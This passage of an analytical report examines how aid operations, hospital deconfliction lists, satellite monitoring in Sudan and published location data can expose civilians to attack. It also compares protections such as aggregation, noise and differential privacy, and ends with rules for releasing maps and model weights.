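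The rules of war don't mention data, but they limit what a government may demand. Parties to a war must let impartial relief pass quickly and without obstruction, though they may inspect it and set conditions, and the state in control of the territory usually has a say over who delivers it. Israel can cite these powers to justify vetting. Its critics can reply that conditions must not be arbitrary, and that a condition which drives out established medical charities obstructs relief. Southey applies the same reasoning to biometrics, arguing that anyone who requires a face scan for food should have to show why it is necessary and why a less intrusive check would not do. If the scan predictably keeps hungry civilians away, it may contribute to starvation as a method of warfare, which the law forbids.

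Armed forces that use the data for targeting must by law do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Matching a face in a food queue to a name on a watchlist does not meet that standard by itself. The match may be wrong, and even a correct match shows only that the person is on the list, which may include civil servants or relatives who are not lawful targets.

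Enforcement is weakest where private companies do the work. The Montreux Document, an international text on private military companies, sets out states' duties but is not binding, and Southey notes that it does not directly cover intelligence-style data work. The industry's code of conduct has an association that can withdraw a company's certification, but this matters little if the company's clients do not require certification. Southey proposes that donors require it, along with outside audits, a ban on passing data to warring parties and proof of deletion when a project ends.

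Agencies also struggle to enforce their own rules. WFP's inspector general reviewed nine country offices and found that some had built data protection into their procedures while others had no such measures. The agency had cut its regional data protection posts in 2025, and its central privacy office, short of staff and money, mostly dealt with problems after they arose. Country office staff may therefore have no specialist nearby to ask whether they should refuse an official's demand for a list.

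## Locations published or handed over during wars

People trying to protect civilians sometimes reveal locations themselves. An aid team searching for refugees can show anyone watching where the refugees are, and a monitor who publishes images of an advancing army informs that army's enemy as well as the people in its path. It is usually easy to confirm that the information got out, but very hard to find out whether or how anyone used it.

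### Refugees in the forests of Zaire

After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, more than a million Rwandans fled to eastern Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Most were Hutu civilians, but the camps also sheltered soldiers and militiamen who had carried out the genocide against the Tutsi. In late 1996, Rwanda's army and its ally the ADFL, a Congolese rebel coalition, attacked the camps. Many refugees went home, but many others fled west into the forest, and aid groups followed them.

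MSF's *The Hunting and Killing of Rwandan Refugees in Zaire-Congo* (2026) records that in April 1997 the medical charity condemned killings by the two forces on the route from Bukavu to Shabunda, and their use of aid organisations "as a lure" to bring refugees out of hiding. According to another MSF document, aid drew people out of the forest onto the road, where witnesses said soldiers then killed them. The rebels also made aid teams travel with liaison officers, who could see whatever the teams found. The refugees had little food or medicine, so the arrival of an aid team was enough to reveal where they were, without any database.

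Other evidence confirms the killings. A 2010 UN report on the worst crimes committed in the country between 1993 and 2003 describes apparently systematic killings of Hutu refugees by the same forces, including around Shabunda. MSF's study of deaths among refugees who had reached Congo-Brazzaville by July 1997 also confirmed how many people the attackers had killed during the flight. But a count of deaths can't show how the killers found their victims, so that part of the accusation rests on witnesses and on what MSF's own teams saw.

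This is still the best evidence in this section that attackers used a protective effort to find people, because witnesses described both the lure and the killing. It does not show how many of the dead would have lived if the aid teams had stayed away. The soldiers controlled the roads and may have found many refugees without help, while others would have starved in the forest. Comparing the dates and places of the killings with MSF's travel records would help, especially if the comparison included roads that no aid team had used, and so would testimony from the liaison officers. The aid also did less good than MSF had hoped, because MSF could reach people only sporadically.

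In 2009, MSF accused the Congolese army of using a vaccination campaign as bait. On 17 October, MSF teams were vaccinating thousands of children against measles at seven sites in eastern Congo, in areas held by the FDLR, a Rwandan Hutu armed group. Magill's *Congolese army use humanitarian camps 'as bait'* reports that the army attacked despite having guaranteed the teams' safety. The Daily Beast's *Congolese Army Attacks Hutu Refugees* reports that the army rejected the accusation. An army planning an offensive in the area might have attacked on a vaccination day by chance, but attacks around seven sites are harder to explain that way. The army's orders for that day could settle whether it chose the date because of the vaccinations.

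### Syria's list of places not to bomb

In Syria, the UN gave armed forces lists of hospital and aid-site locations through a system called humanitarian notification, or deconfliction. Aid groups could volunteer a site's coordinates to OCHA, which passed them to Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition. Syria's government did not receive the list directly, but its ally Russia could share it.

The list was supposed to keep pilots from bombing hospitals by mistake. It also made it harder for an air force to claim afterwards that it had not known what a building was. Neither does much to stop a commander who wants to destroy hospitals, and many Syrian medics believed they faced such commanders. In February 2016 air strikes destroyed an MSF-supported hospital in Maarat al-Numan, in the north-west, and killed 25 people. MSF had not given Russia or Syria its coordinates because the staff feared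 this would make them a target. In June 2019 the UN's relief chief, Mark Lowcock, told the Security Council that some aid groups thought handing over coordinates made them targets.

The New York Times obtained the locations of 182 listed sites from five relief groups and reported in December 2019 that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them since April, all hospitals or clinics. One listed site, the surgical hospital in Kafr Nabl, came under attack in May 2019 and again in July.

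The UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a board of inquiry to examine seven incidents in the north-west at sites that were supposed to be on the list or to have UN support. According to the summary of its findings published in April 2020, the board found it "highly probable" that Syria's government "and/or its allies" had attacked three health facilities, a school and a refuge for children. The summary does not name Russia. The board also found that armed opposition groups had probably shelled a Palestinian refugee camp in Aleppo. It could not visit the sites because Syria did not grant it visas, and it made no findings on legal responsibility because it was not a court. It found weaknesses in how the UN ran the list, but did not find that anyone had used the list to choose targets. Guterres appointed Jan Egeland, a former UN relief chief, to advise on improvements.

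Russia had complained that some of the listed coordinates were wrong, and in June 2020 it announced that it would no longer take part in the system.

### Why an attack on a listed site proves so little

The 27 damaged sites are about 15% of the 182 that the newspaper knew about. This figure means little without the share of similar unlisted sites damaged over the same months. If that share was also 15%, the list probably made no difference overall. If it was 30%, the list may have protected people, and if it was 5%, there would be good reason to suspect that attackers used it.

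Even that comparison could mislead. Hospitals in the most dangerous places had the most reason to join the list, so listed sites might suffer more attacks even if no pilot ever saw the list. The list could also have prevented some accidental strikes while aiding some deliberate ones, and the two effects would partly cancel out.

An attack soon after a site joins the list looks more suspicious, but coincidences are common when bombing is heavy. Suppose that 60 hospitals join on the same day and that each already has a 1% chance of coming under attack on any given day:

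- chance of an attack on one hospital within a week: 1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8%
- hospitals attacked within a week: 60 × 0.068 ≈ 4

Even if nobody had used the list, about four hospitals would have been attacked within a week of being added to it. The attackers may also have known the locations for years. Hospitals are large, busy buildings, and Syrian and Russian aircraft had plenty of time to photograph the area. The attackers had already found Kafr Nabl's hospital once, so they did not need the list to find it again.

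Evidence that an attack was deliberate doesn't show where the attacker got the coordinates. The New York Times had recordings of Russian air force radio from May 2019, in which a ground controller read a pilot the coordinates of a hospital shortly before a strike. This is strong evidence that the pilot aimed the strike, but the controller could have taken the coordinates from the UN's list, a drone or an informer.

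Mistakes in the list could help show whether attackers used it or found the sites through drones or informers. Some relief groups had given the UN wrong coordinates for their own sites. If a group had mistakenly listed its clinic at an empty field 600 metres away and a bomb hit that field, the list would be the obvious explanation, because a drone operator or an informer would have no reason to make the same mistake. It would also be hard to explain in any other way if a controller read out coordinates that matched the list to the last decimal place. The most direct proof would be a targeting file that cites the list as its source, but only the attackers could supply that.

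An American gunship killed 42 people at an MSF hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, four days after MSF had last sent the hospital's coordinates to US forces. From outside, it looked much as if US forces had used the coordinates for targeting, but the US military's investigation, published the next year, found that the crew had been looking for a different building and did not have the list of protected sites on board. Headquarters had the list but did not notice that the target was on it. MSF objected that a military should not investigate itself and called for an independent inquiry.

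In Syria, a party that bombed hospitals is documented to have had access to the list. It is plausible but unproven that this party used the list to choose targets. The list may also have protected some hospitals, but that is unproven too, because a pilot who decides not to bomb a hospital rarely leaves public evidence of the decision.

### Watching an army from space

The Satellite Sentinel Project began publishing military positions in late January 2011, shortly after southern Sudan voted for independence. The actor George Clooney co-founded it, and analysts at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative studied images from the company DigitalGlobe. They hoped to deter a new civil war and to warn civilians. *While We Watched*, an assessment by former project staff (Raymond, Davies and colleagues, 2013), explains that they first released reports at about 7 a.m. in East Africa so that people in danger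 would hear them. Soldiers on both sides could also hear these reports.

Over the next 15 months the team published 28 reports. *Making the World a Witness*, the Satellite Sentinel Project's record of this period, describes how the team saw roads, a fuel depot and attack helicopters appear within reach of Abyei, a region that both sides claimed. The team warned that the Sudanese army would invade, and the army took Abyei town on 21 May 2011. Raymond, Card and Baker (2014) write in *A New Forensics* that over 30,000 residents fled and more than a third of the town's buildings were razed. The warning did not stop the invasion. It may have helped some people leave in time, but confirming this would require interviews with residents about when and why they left.

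In its next major warning, on 23 September 2011, the project reported a force of at least brigade size within 64 kilometres of Kurmuk, a rebel-held town near Ethiopia. According to the project's record, the army captured Kurmuk 40 days later, on 2 November. Beard (2014), in *The ethics of drone surveillance is presaged by what's happening with satellites*, nevertheless writes that the attack never happened and that the warning may have prevented it. The publicity might have delayed the attack, but the army might also have needed the time to prepare.

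Those 40 days could have helped civilians. However, UNHCR reported on the day of the warning that about 1,500 refugees had already passed through Kurmuk to Ethiopia because of air strikes. Many people therefore knew they were in danger without the satellite warning. The rebels who held the town could also have used the warning to prepare its defence. To show that the warning protected people, researchers would need to find residents who heard it and left because of it.

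There is better evidence that the army read the reports. Global Brief's *Crisis Mapping Needs an Ethical Compass* (2012), an article by members of the project, describes soldiers covering or camouflaging vehicles soon after the project revealed their position. Helicopter gunships apparently left one airbase within three hours of a report's release, on a day when the government denounced the project twice. Helicopters often move for other reasons, but the timing suggests the army used the reports to learn what outsiders could see. If so, publishing them made its forces harder to watch, which could make later warnings less reliable.

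The analysts could also be wrong. Raymond, who ran the project's operations, recalled in The Record's *Tracking atrocities in Sudan* that the team once mistook a herd of longhorn cattle for infantry moving through a mountain pass towards a village. A colleague from a satellite company caught the error. Publishing it could have caused villagers to flee needlessly or drawn real fighters to the pass.

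### Helping the other side

Sudan's army accused the project of giving information to the SPLM-N, the rebel movement it was fighting in the south. In ReliefWeb's *Satellite Images Show Artillery Barrage in S. Kordofan*, Raymond replied that the project was impartial, released no GPS coordinates and showed army positions only when they threatened civilians.

Leaving out the coordinates gave limited protection. The Satellite Sentinel Project's *Chokepoint* (January 2012) labelled an army fortification at Toroge, the town and the roads out of it. It placed the site on the main route that civilians used to reach South Sudan, about 45 kilometres from a refugee camp at Yida, and described 80 to 90 tent-like structures, artillery and armoured vehicles. Anyone who knew the area could have found the position from these details.

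Rebels reportedly retook Toroge on 27 February, a month after the report. They had held the town until the army's offensive a few weeks earlier and were fighting there when the images came out, so they probably knew where the army was, but the count of tents and vehicles could have been new to them. The project still had a strong reason to publish, because the army's position blocked an escape route and refugees needed to know that the road was closed. However, it could have warned refugees without describing the army's equipment.

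A more troubling sequence began two days before that report, on 25 January, when Satellite Sentinel Project's *Siege* (2012) warned that road crews in one area were within 10 kilometres of finishing the roads that tanks would need to enter the Kauda Valley, a rebel stronghold. On 28 January rebels captured Chinese road workers in the same state. The capture is well documented, but those involved gave different accounts of it.

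| Account | What happened | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels | Captured after the rebels fought the army and destroyed a military convoy; held for their own safety | 29 Chinese |
| Army | Rebels attacked a construction company's compound; there was no battle | 70 civilians captured, most of them Chinese |
| State governor | Rebels attacked a company building a vital road | 35 employees, most of them Chinese |
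| Employer | Rebels attacked a road project | More than 20 Chinese missing |

*Sudan rebels holding 29 Chinese workers* (Laessing and Abdelaziz, 2012) gives the army's and rebels' figures, and *Chinese company attacked in South Kordofan* (Sudan Tribune, 2012) gives the governor's. AFP's *Sudan army frees 14 kidnapped Chinese* includes the rebels' story about the convoy and the employer's statement. The rebels released the 29 workers in early February.

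The capture came only three days after the report described such roads as preparation for an attack, so rebels who read it would have had a fresh reason to stop the work. But they already had good reasons to do so. The state's governor had said in October 2011 that the road projects would be "the weapon for defeating the enemies", and people living nearby could see the crews for themselves. The capture took place between the towns of Al-Abbasiya and Rashad, in the north-east of the state, and the rebels linked it to a fight with a convoy rather than to a planned raid on the road.

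None of these accounts mentions the satellite report, so it is plausible but undocumented that the rebels used it. An investigator would first have to check whether the report showed that stretch of road. Messages between rebel commanders mentioning the report, or an account from a fighter who had used it, would be much stronger evidence. It also matters when the rebels started planning, since a plan made before 25 January could not have come from the report.

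The project's staff became worried even without a proven case. In their 2012 article, Raymond and two colleagues asked whether crisis mappers sometimes unintentionally gave "bad actors" useful intelligence. They warned that even a map of food distribution points or MSF clinics could attract armed men. Raymond and colleagues later wrote that predicting attacks had forced them to weigh the effects of publishing when the warring parties were in the audience. They also thought Clooney's campaign against Sudan's government had made the project look biased. That could endanger the project's sources on the ground, because an army that sees monitors as part of the enemy may see their sources the same way.

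The benefits were smaller than the founders had hoped. Raymond and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not show that the project had changed the calculations of the warring parties or of foreign governments. They described its impact as indirect, through drawing the attention of the public and policymakers to Sudan. The project also left a record of alleged atrocities, and International Criminal Court investigators used some of its images. It could have built that record with less risk by delaying publication, because an image of a burnt village is still evidence six months later, when the troop positions in it are out of date. Only warnings need to be published quickly, and they are the hardest reports to publish safely.

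### El Fasher and El Obeid

Raymond now runs the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale, which has followed Sudan's current war since 2023. The US State Department funded the early work and used it in ceasefire talks, according to Sudan War Monitor's *American-funded conflict monitors release report with satellite photos*. Images are now far more frequent than in 2011, and the lab compares them with online videos and news reports. Automated fire detection, which Atwal and colleagues tested in and around El Fasher, could speed up some of this work.

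The paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) besieged El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur, for about 18 months. In 2025 the Yale lab reported that the RSF was building earth walls around the city. Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF builds network of earth walls around el-Fasher* quotes its warning that the walls were creating "a literal kill box". On 26 September the lab published a map of the near-total encirclement, which Sudan Tribune's *Siege of Sudan's El-Fasher escalates with near-total encirclement, Yale report finds* (2025) reproduced. The RSF took the city a month later. AFP's *New satellite images suggest mass killings persist in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025) reports that within days the lab found signs that mass killings were continuing.

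The RSF would have learned little from a map of the walls, because its own men had built them. The map could have helped the army attack them and residents find a way out. But if it showed a gap that people were using to escape, the RSF could also have used it to find and close that gap. As at Abyei, the warnings were accurate and the city still fell. Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF waged starvation campaign* describes a later study of razed farming communities around El Fasher, which may help to prove deliberate starvation. This work is easier to defend because it was published after the city fell, when the images could no longer endanger the farmers in the same way.

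The lab was more guarded about El Obeid, an army-held city that the RSF threatened next. In January 2026 it reported that the army and its allies were building earthworks along the main exits and around important infrastructure. It declined to give further operational details, citing civilian safety, according to Dabanga's *Possible siege preparations around North Kordofan capital, El Obeid* (2026). This makes sense, since a detailed plan of the defences could help the RSF attack a city full of displaced people.

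The lab did publish some information about civilians. That month it reported roughly 100 new burial mounds at two named cemeteries, where images also showed people gathering, Sudan Tribune wrote. A later report counted more than 700 new shelters in the city's displacement camps within a month, along with at least 14 army checkpoints and 50 kilometres of berms and trenches, according to IntelliNews' *Sudanese paramilitary massing for El Obeid assault targeting key civilian infrastructure*. The shelter count helps aid groups plan, and the camps would be hard to hide anyway. Publishing the number of checkpoints also reveals less than publishing their positions. Still, the second report disclosed more about the defences than the lab had been willing to in January. The lab may have decided that the RSF already knew about defences that large.

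The lab also continues to publish military information about the other side. Andersen, Chausse and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of Military Assistance to RSF at ENDF Base in Asosa, Ethiopia*, identified an Ethiopian army base where they found evidence of help for the RSF. Such a report can put pressure on Ethiopia to stop, but it also names a place that Sudan's army might want to bomb. Withholding details works best when the side that wants them has no other source. GPS News' *In Sudan, satellite images uncover atrocities in El-Fasher* notes that several companies now photograph the globe every day, so a warring party with money or a foreign backer may not need the lab.

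Raymond told The Record in 2023 that he had not found a way to measure whether monitoring protects people. He also said the lab had to let the fighters know they were being watched without giving them "an intelligence advantage". Researchers could compare attacks on towns the lab had warned about with attacks on similar towns it had not. But the lab issues warnings where it expects attacks, so those towns would probably suffer more attacks even if every warning helped. Interviews with survivors could show whether a warning had reached them and changed what they did. Proof that a warning had helped an attacker would have to come from the attackers' messages or from fighters willing to talk.

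## Blurring, aggregation and noise as protection

Monitors and aid agencies can usually reduce the risk of publishing data without withholding all of it. They can remove names, merge small areas, leave out small counts, lower the resolution, delay publication or add random noise to the figures. All of these measures make the data less useful to an attacker, and most also make it less useful for aid work.

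| Technique | What it makes harder | What stays visible | Cost to aid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names | Looking up a person | Unusual combinations of details | Staff cannot match families across lists |
| Merging areas or lowering resolution | Finding one home | The district or town | Supplies may go to the wrong village |
| Suppressing small counts | Picking out people in small groups | Every large group | Small groups may seem not to exist |
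| Delaying publication | Catching people on the move | Camps that stay in place | Too late for rescue |
| Adding noise | Telling whether one person is in the data | Every large group | Small counts become unreliable |

Blurring protects less when someone publishes many blurred versions of the same thing. Google's researchers combined 32 coarse Sentinel-2 images to recover detail that no single image contained. A similar problem affects a method of hiding people's locations in which they publish an enlarged region instead of their true position. *Learning to Attack* (2025) describes an attack that uses the sequence of regions to infer the true positions more accurately.

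### Traces without names

Removing names is the easiest way to protect data, but often the weakest. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Improving the management of sensitive data on HDX* explains that people can often still identify a survey respondent by combining answers to different questions.

Movement records are even harder to make anonymous because few people share the same routine. The evidence that four places and times can single out 95% of people comes from *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013), which used 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. Singling someone out means that only one trace in the dataset fits what the attacker already knows, perhaps from seeing the person on four occasions. The attacker can then see everywhere else that person went. Blurring the data helped surprisingly little. Uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root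 of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth:

- 10^(−1/10) ≈ 0.79

People who seldom use their phones are less exposed. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015), four location points were enough to single out nearly 75% of frequent callers in Shenzhen, China, but frequent callers made up only 37% of the city's phone users.

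Critics argued that the high figures came from small datasets, and one estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye tested this argument in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), using three months of records from one million people. Four points singled out 98% of them, and a model based on the same data predicted 93% for a dataset of 60 million. Even their most cautious estimate for that size was 22%, far above the 5% risk that the Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

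Newer work has also recovered the place and dates that a dataset's publishers had hidden. Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues (2024), in *YJMob100K*, published the movements of 100,000 phone users in an unnamed Japanese city. They rounded the data to 500-metre squares and half-hour periods and hid the dates. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, used the pattern of busy and quiet squares to identify the city as Nagoya, and the pattern of holidays to work out that the data began on 15 September 2019. Two points were then enough to single out about 97% of the users, though the researchers did not try to name anyone.

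In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) created artificial phone traces around the real home and work addresses of 43 consenting volunteers in Switzerland. They then had AI agents try to name the volunteers by searching the public web without human help. The agents named 18 people correctly and one wrongly. Only 25 of the volunteers were identifiable from public sources, so the agents found 72% of those they could have found. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $22,400. In a 2007 study, a researcher who looked up drivers' homes in an online phone directory named only about 5% of 172 drivers.

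Refugees would probably be harder to name from public sources. The agents did best with people listed in a public residential register, and tents in a camp are not listed in one. But a hostile state may have its own registers, a type of source the Swiss study did not use. The sample was also small, so the success rate is only a rough guide even for Switzerland.

### Totals and differential privacy

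Publishing totals instead of individual traces is much safer, but totals can still reveal who is in the data. In *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, Guan, Guépin and colleagues (2024) tried to tell whether a particular person belonged to a group of 1,000, using only counts of visitors to each place over time and knowledge of where that person had been. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their attack scored 0.99. This matters if being in the data is itself sensitive, for example if the counts cover only patients of an HIV clinic.

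A common defence is to withhold counts below a threshold. *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock, 2023) gives thresholds of 10 and 15 as examples from US government agencies. But a reader can sometimes recover a missing count by subtraction. If the published figures show 412 displaced people in a district, and 250 and 156 in two of its three villages, the third village has 6.

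Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one record from a published result:

- Pr(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D₂) ∈ S)

D₁ and D₂ are any two datasets that differ in one record. M is the program that calculates and publishes the result, including its random noise, and S is any set of possible results. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0, both datasets produce every result equally often, so the result reveals nothing about the record or anything else in the data. A larger ε allows more accurate results but weakens the protection.

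The Laplace mechanism is the usual way to meet this limit for a count. It adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides:

- published count = true count + noise
- standard deviation of the noise = √2 × Δ ÷ ε

Δ is the most that one record can change the count. After adding noise, agencies can round the count and replace negative values with zero without weakening the protection.

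### A camp of 3,000 people

Suppose a map cell holds 3,000 displaced people. Each person changes the count by at most one, so Δ is 1, and the agency sets ε to 1:

- standard deviation = √2 × 1 ÷ 1 ≈ 1.4

The published figure will be within three of the true one about 95% of the time. An aid planner can treat the figure as nearly exact, but anyone looking for the camp will see it as clearly as before the noise was added.

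Someone who wants to know whether a particular woman is in the camp learns much less, even if they know that the other 2,999 people are there. The true count is 3,000 with her and 2,999 without her, and either could easily produce a published figure of 3,001. The formula ensures that no result can favour one possibility over the other by a factor of more than e, or about 2.7. An attacker who starts out thinking that the two are equally likely can therefore become at most 73% sure:

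- 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 1) ≈ 0.73

That leaves the attacker with meaningful doubt but does not provide complete secrecy. With an ε of 0.1, the attacker could be at most 52% sure. The standard deviation would rise to 14, which is still tiny for a camp of this size, so the agency could use the stronger protection.

Families are harder to hide than individuals. If a family of five is either all there or all absent, differential privacy with an ε of 1 limits the change in an attacker's odds that they are there to a factor of e⁵, or about 148. An attacker who started at even odds could become more than 99% sure.

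Repeated releases also weaken the protection. If the agency published the count every day for 30 days with fresh noise, and the camp's population did not change, anyone could average the results and cut the noise's standard deviation from 1.4 to about 0.26, which is small enough to expose one person. The agency could instead divide an ε of 1 among the 30 days. Each day's noise would then have a standard deviation of 42, which hardly matters for a count of 3,000 people but would make a count of 40 useless.

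Movement data have a similar problem because one person appears in many counts. Some methods add only enough noise to hide a single visit. The attack by Guan and colleagues still scored above 0.9 against such noise at an ε of 1. It scored 0.84 on phone records even when the attacker knew only a tenth of the person's visits. They conclude that the noise must protect everything a person does, or at least everything in one day. This requires far more noise. If one person can add to 200 counts, Δ is 200 and the standard deviation in each count is 283.

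Some datasets leak less. An earlier version of the attack scored only 0.62 to 0.63 on Afghan phone data before Kohli and colleagues added noise. They also calculated how much the protection weakens as trips add up. With an ε of 0.5 for each trip between provinces, the average person's total reached 7 over 305 days, which by the definition above allows a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100. For a one-week release after the 2008 Lake Kivu earthquake in Rwanda, the average total was only 0.77. A short emergency release is therefore much easier to protect than a permanent tracking service.

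### Protecting a group

Differential privacy hides a person but not a camp because it limits the effect of one record, and the camp contains 3,000. To hide the whole camp as well as it hides one person, the agency would have to set Δ to 3,000:

- standard deviation = √2 × 3,000 ÷ 1 ≈ 4,243

That much noise could easily make an empty field look like a camp of 4,000 people. A better formula would not solve this, because any figure accurate enough to show where 3,000 people need food also reveals their location.

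Group privacy is protection against people who want to locate or profile a group, whether or not they can name its members. Raymond, of the Satellite Sentinel Project, coined the term "demographically identifiable information" for data that make it possible to locate or profile a group. Masinde, Gevaert and colleagues (2023) use Raymond's definition in *Threat Modelling for Geodata in the Humanitarian Context*. The definition covers tracking a group as well as identifying it. It applies equally to tent maps and aid registers, and is too broad to show which datasets are dangerous.

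A model can also reveal a sensitive group by accident. Aid workers may classify houses by roof type to predict flood damage, since roofs can indicate how strong a building is and how poor its owners are. In northern Rakhine, where Rohingya houses typically had thatched roofs, a map of thatched houses could have shown roughly where Rohingya lived.

Individual consent offers little protection here. If 500 of 3,000 people in one place refuse to be counted, the map still shows the other 2,500 there.

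### The mosaic effect

Harmless datasets can reveal sensitive information once someone combines them. Data specialists call this the mosaic effect. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data environment mapping to assess the mosaic effect* gives an example with three statistics about a refugee camp:

- Three residents are aged 70 or older.
- All residents aged 65 or older are Muslim.
- The oldest man is aged between 60 and 64.

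Together these statistics show that the three oldest residents are Muslim women, although they include no names. Suppressing the first statistic because its count is small would hide how many of these women there are, but the other two would still show that any resident aged 65 or older is a Muslim woman.

Times and places can reveal religion too. Capotosto (2021), in *The mosaic effect*, describes how a private citizen compared New York taxi records, which contained no names or licence plates, with Islamic prayer times and found drivers whose breaks matched them. A match only suggests that a driver is Muslim, because people take breaks for many reasons, but a hostile state might act even on an unreliable guess. Capotosto points out that records from prepaid aid cards could expose people in the same way, through where and when they withdraw cash and what food they buy. This misuse is plausible,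 but Capotosto gives no actual case of it.

There is plenty of public aid data to combine. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Exploring the mosaic effect on HDX datasets* reports that, of more than 400 datasets about one crisis, 377 shared a column heading with at least one other. A shared heading such as "district" reveals nothing by itself. However, a researcher at the Centre linked records from different surveys that very likely described the same households, and learned more about each household than either survey showed. In 2020, the team that runs the Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX) checked each dataset's disclosure risk separately but did not assess the risk of combining datasets.

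The Centre built a prototype tool to find related datasets on HDX. Capotosto notes that the tool cannot cover data from other sources or data published later. An agency also cannot foresee every use of its own data. For example, Mishra and colleagues used a population map from HDX to identify Nagoya.

### What blurring costs

Aid can go to the wrong place when planners rely on blurred data. Suppose 2,000 displaced people are staying in one of five villages, and the agency publishes only a total for all five. A planner who divides 2,000 rations equally will send 400 to each village, leaving 1,600 of the displaced people without rations.

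Delaying a map's release is most harmful when lives depend on speed. People trapped under rubble rarely survive for more than a few days, so a damage map published two weeks later can help with rebuilding but not with rescue. A two-week delay also does little to stop an attacker from finding a camp that stays in place for years.

Adding noise to population counts makes some empty areas appear inhabited. If an agency added noise with an ε of 1 to 10,000 empty map squares and rounded the results, about 3,000 squares would appear to hold at least one person. Suppressing every count below 10 would remove nearly all of these false counts, but it would also remove most real hamlets with fewer than 10 displaced people. The agency could mark suppressed squares as "withheld" instead of zero so that aid workers know to check them, but an attacker could use the same label to decide where to look.

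Kohli and colleagues used real phone records to test how noise and suppression affect decisions. In a simulated epidemic in Afghanistan, policymakers decided each day where to impose restrictions. With an ε of 0.5, their choices matched those made with the exact data 96–99% of the time for provinces, but only 72–91% of the time for districts, where the counts are smaller.

The method did better at finding the three places that received the most people after the 2015 battle of Kunduz in Afghanistan or the Lake Kivu earthquake. At the same ε, 90–100% of the places it picked matched those from the exact data. But its counts of people who had left were 2.5–8.3% too low, because it suppressed small flows. Stronger protection could increase the error much more. At Kunduz, protecting all of a person's trips together instead of each trip separately raised the error for provinces from 2–3% to 15–18%.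 All these comparisons treat the exact phone data as correct, although those data miss people without phones.

Individual location traces are harder to protect than totals. Mishra and colleagues found that noise strong enough to hide people's homes and workplaces badly distorted the population map, while weaker noise kept the map accurate but gave little protection. This is a good reason to publish totals and keep the traces private.

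The drawbacks of blurring fall mostly on small, scattered groups, because merging, suppression and noise hide them best. Blurring that stops a hostile state from finding a hamlet can also prevent a food convoy from finding it. An agency can reduce this problem by giving the exact figures to a few planners and publishing only the blurred ones, provided it has sound rules on who gets access.

### Geodata triage

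Agencies in an emergency may not have time to study every dataset closely. Masinde and colleagues propose geodata triage, which borrows from the way hospitals sort emergency patients. Staff first consider how each dataset could harm a group, then put it in one of three categories:

| Category | Data | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Sensitive in the current setting, with the most potential for harm | Reduce the risk first |
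| Observation | Harm not yet clear, or staff plan to use or combine the data | Keep watching |
| Non-action | Checked, stored securely and not in use | None for now |

A dataset's category can change with events. For instance, maps showing which groups live in a flood-prone area would become more sensitive if two countries started fighting over it. The proposal's main strength is that it accounts for such changes. The privacy parameter ε measures how well a count hides one person, but it doesn't account for whether the local government wants to expel everyone in the camp.

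The proposal's main weakness is that it has no way to measure harm, so two people could put the same map in different categories. Masinde and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is subjective, but offer no ways to reduce the risks that staff find. A peer reviewer of the journal version, *Group-Privacy Threats for Geodata in the Humanitarian Context*, asked for a clear process and called the reliance on individual judgement "completely unsatisfying". Masinde and colleagues also want agencies to explain their choices openly, which could draw attention to the most sensitive data.

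The non-action category seems too lenient. It is based on the assumption that the threats do not apply to data in secure storage, but the 2021 attack on the Red Cross exposed encrypted records on protected servers. Deleting unneeded data would be safer.

Staff could make triage more consistent by starting with questions whose answers they can check: which group the data reveal, who has threatened that group, how soon the data will be out of date and which aid workers need the exact version. They would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the Centre for Humanitarian Data's 5% threshold applies to re-identifying individuals and has no equivalent for groups.

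## Rules for releasing models and maps

An agency can publish a blurred map and give the exact one to a few planners, but someone has to decide who those planners are and what they may do with it. Someone also has to decide who can use the models that make such maps, and for what. Publishers have set very different rules for this, and how much control they keep depends on what they release.

### What each release gives away

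A project that finds tents in satellite images can release its work in several parts. Training images and labels show a network what a tent looks like, and code trains and runs the network. Weights are the numbers the network has learned, so someone who has them can skip the training. A finished map shows where the tents are, so its users don't need the model. An online query service keeps the model on its owner's computers and sends users only the results.

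| Released item | What the recipient still needs | What the owner still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Labels, code, computing power | Newer images |
| Labels | Matching images, code, computing power | Corrections and additions |
| Code | Images, labels, computing power | Later versions |
| Weights | Current images and the skill to run the model | Later versions |
| Finished map | Nothing, until it goes out of date | Updates |
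| Query service | An account | Who uses it, for which places and how often |

Nobody can recall published weights, because they are an ordinary file that anyone can copy. OlmoEarth, a family of models for analysing satellite images, shows how small such files can be. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released it in November 2025. The largest model has 361 million parameters, according to Ai2's *A library for developing earth system foundation models*. If each takes up four bytes:

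- 361,000,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.4 gigabytes

The OlmoEarth models fit on a memory stick, and the smallest would fit in an email. Ai2's *Introducing OlmoEarth Platform* (2025) says users can run the models "entirely offline", where Ai2 cannot see how they are used or switch them off. Ai2's download page for the smallest model, *OlmoEarth v1 Nano*, shows 3,590 downloads in one month, though some may be repeat downloads by the same people. Deleting the page would not delete the copies already downloaded.

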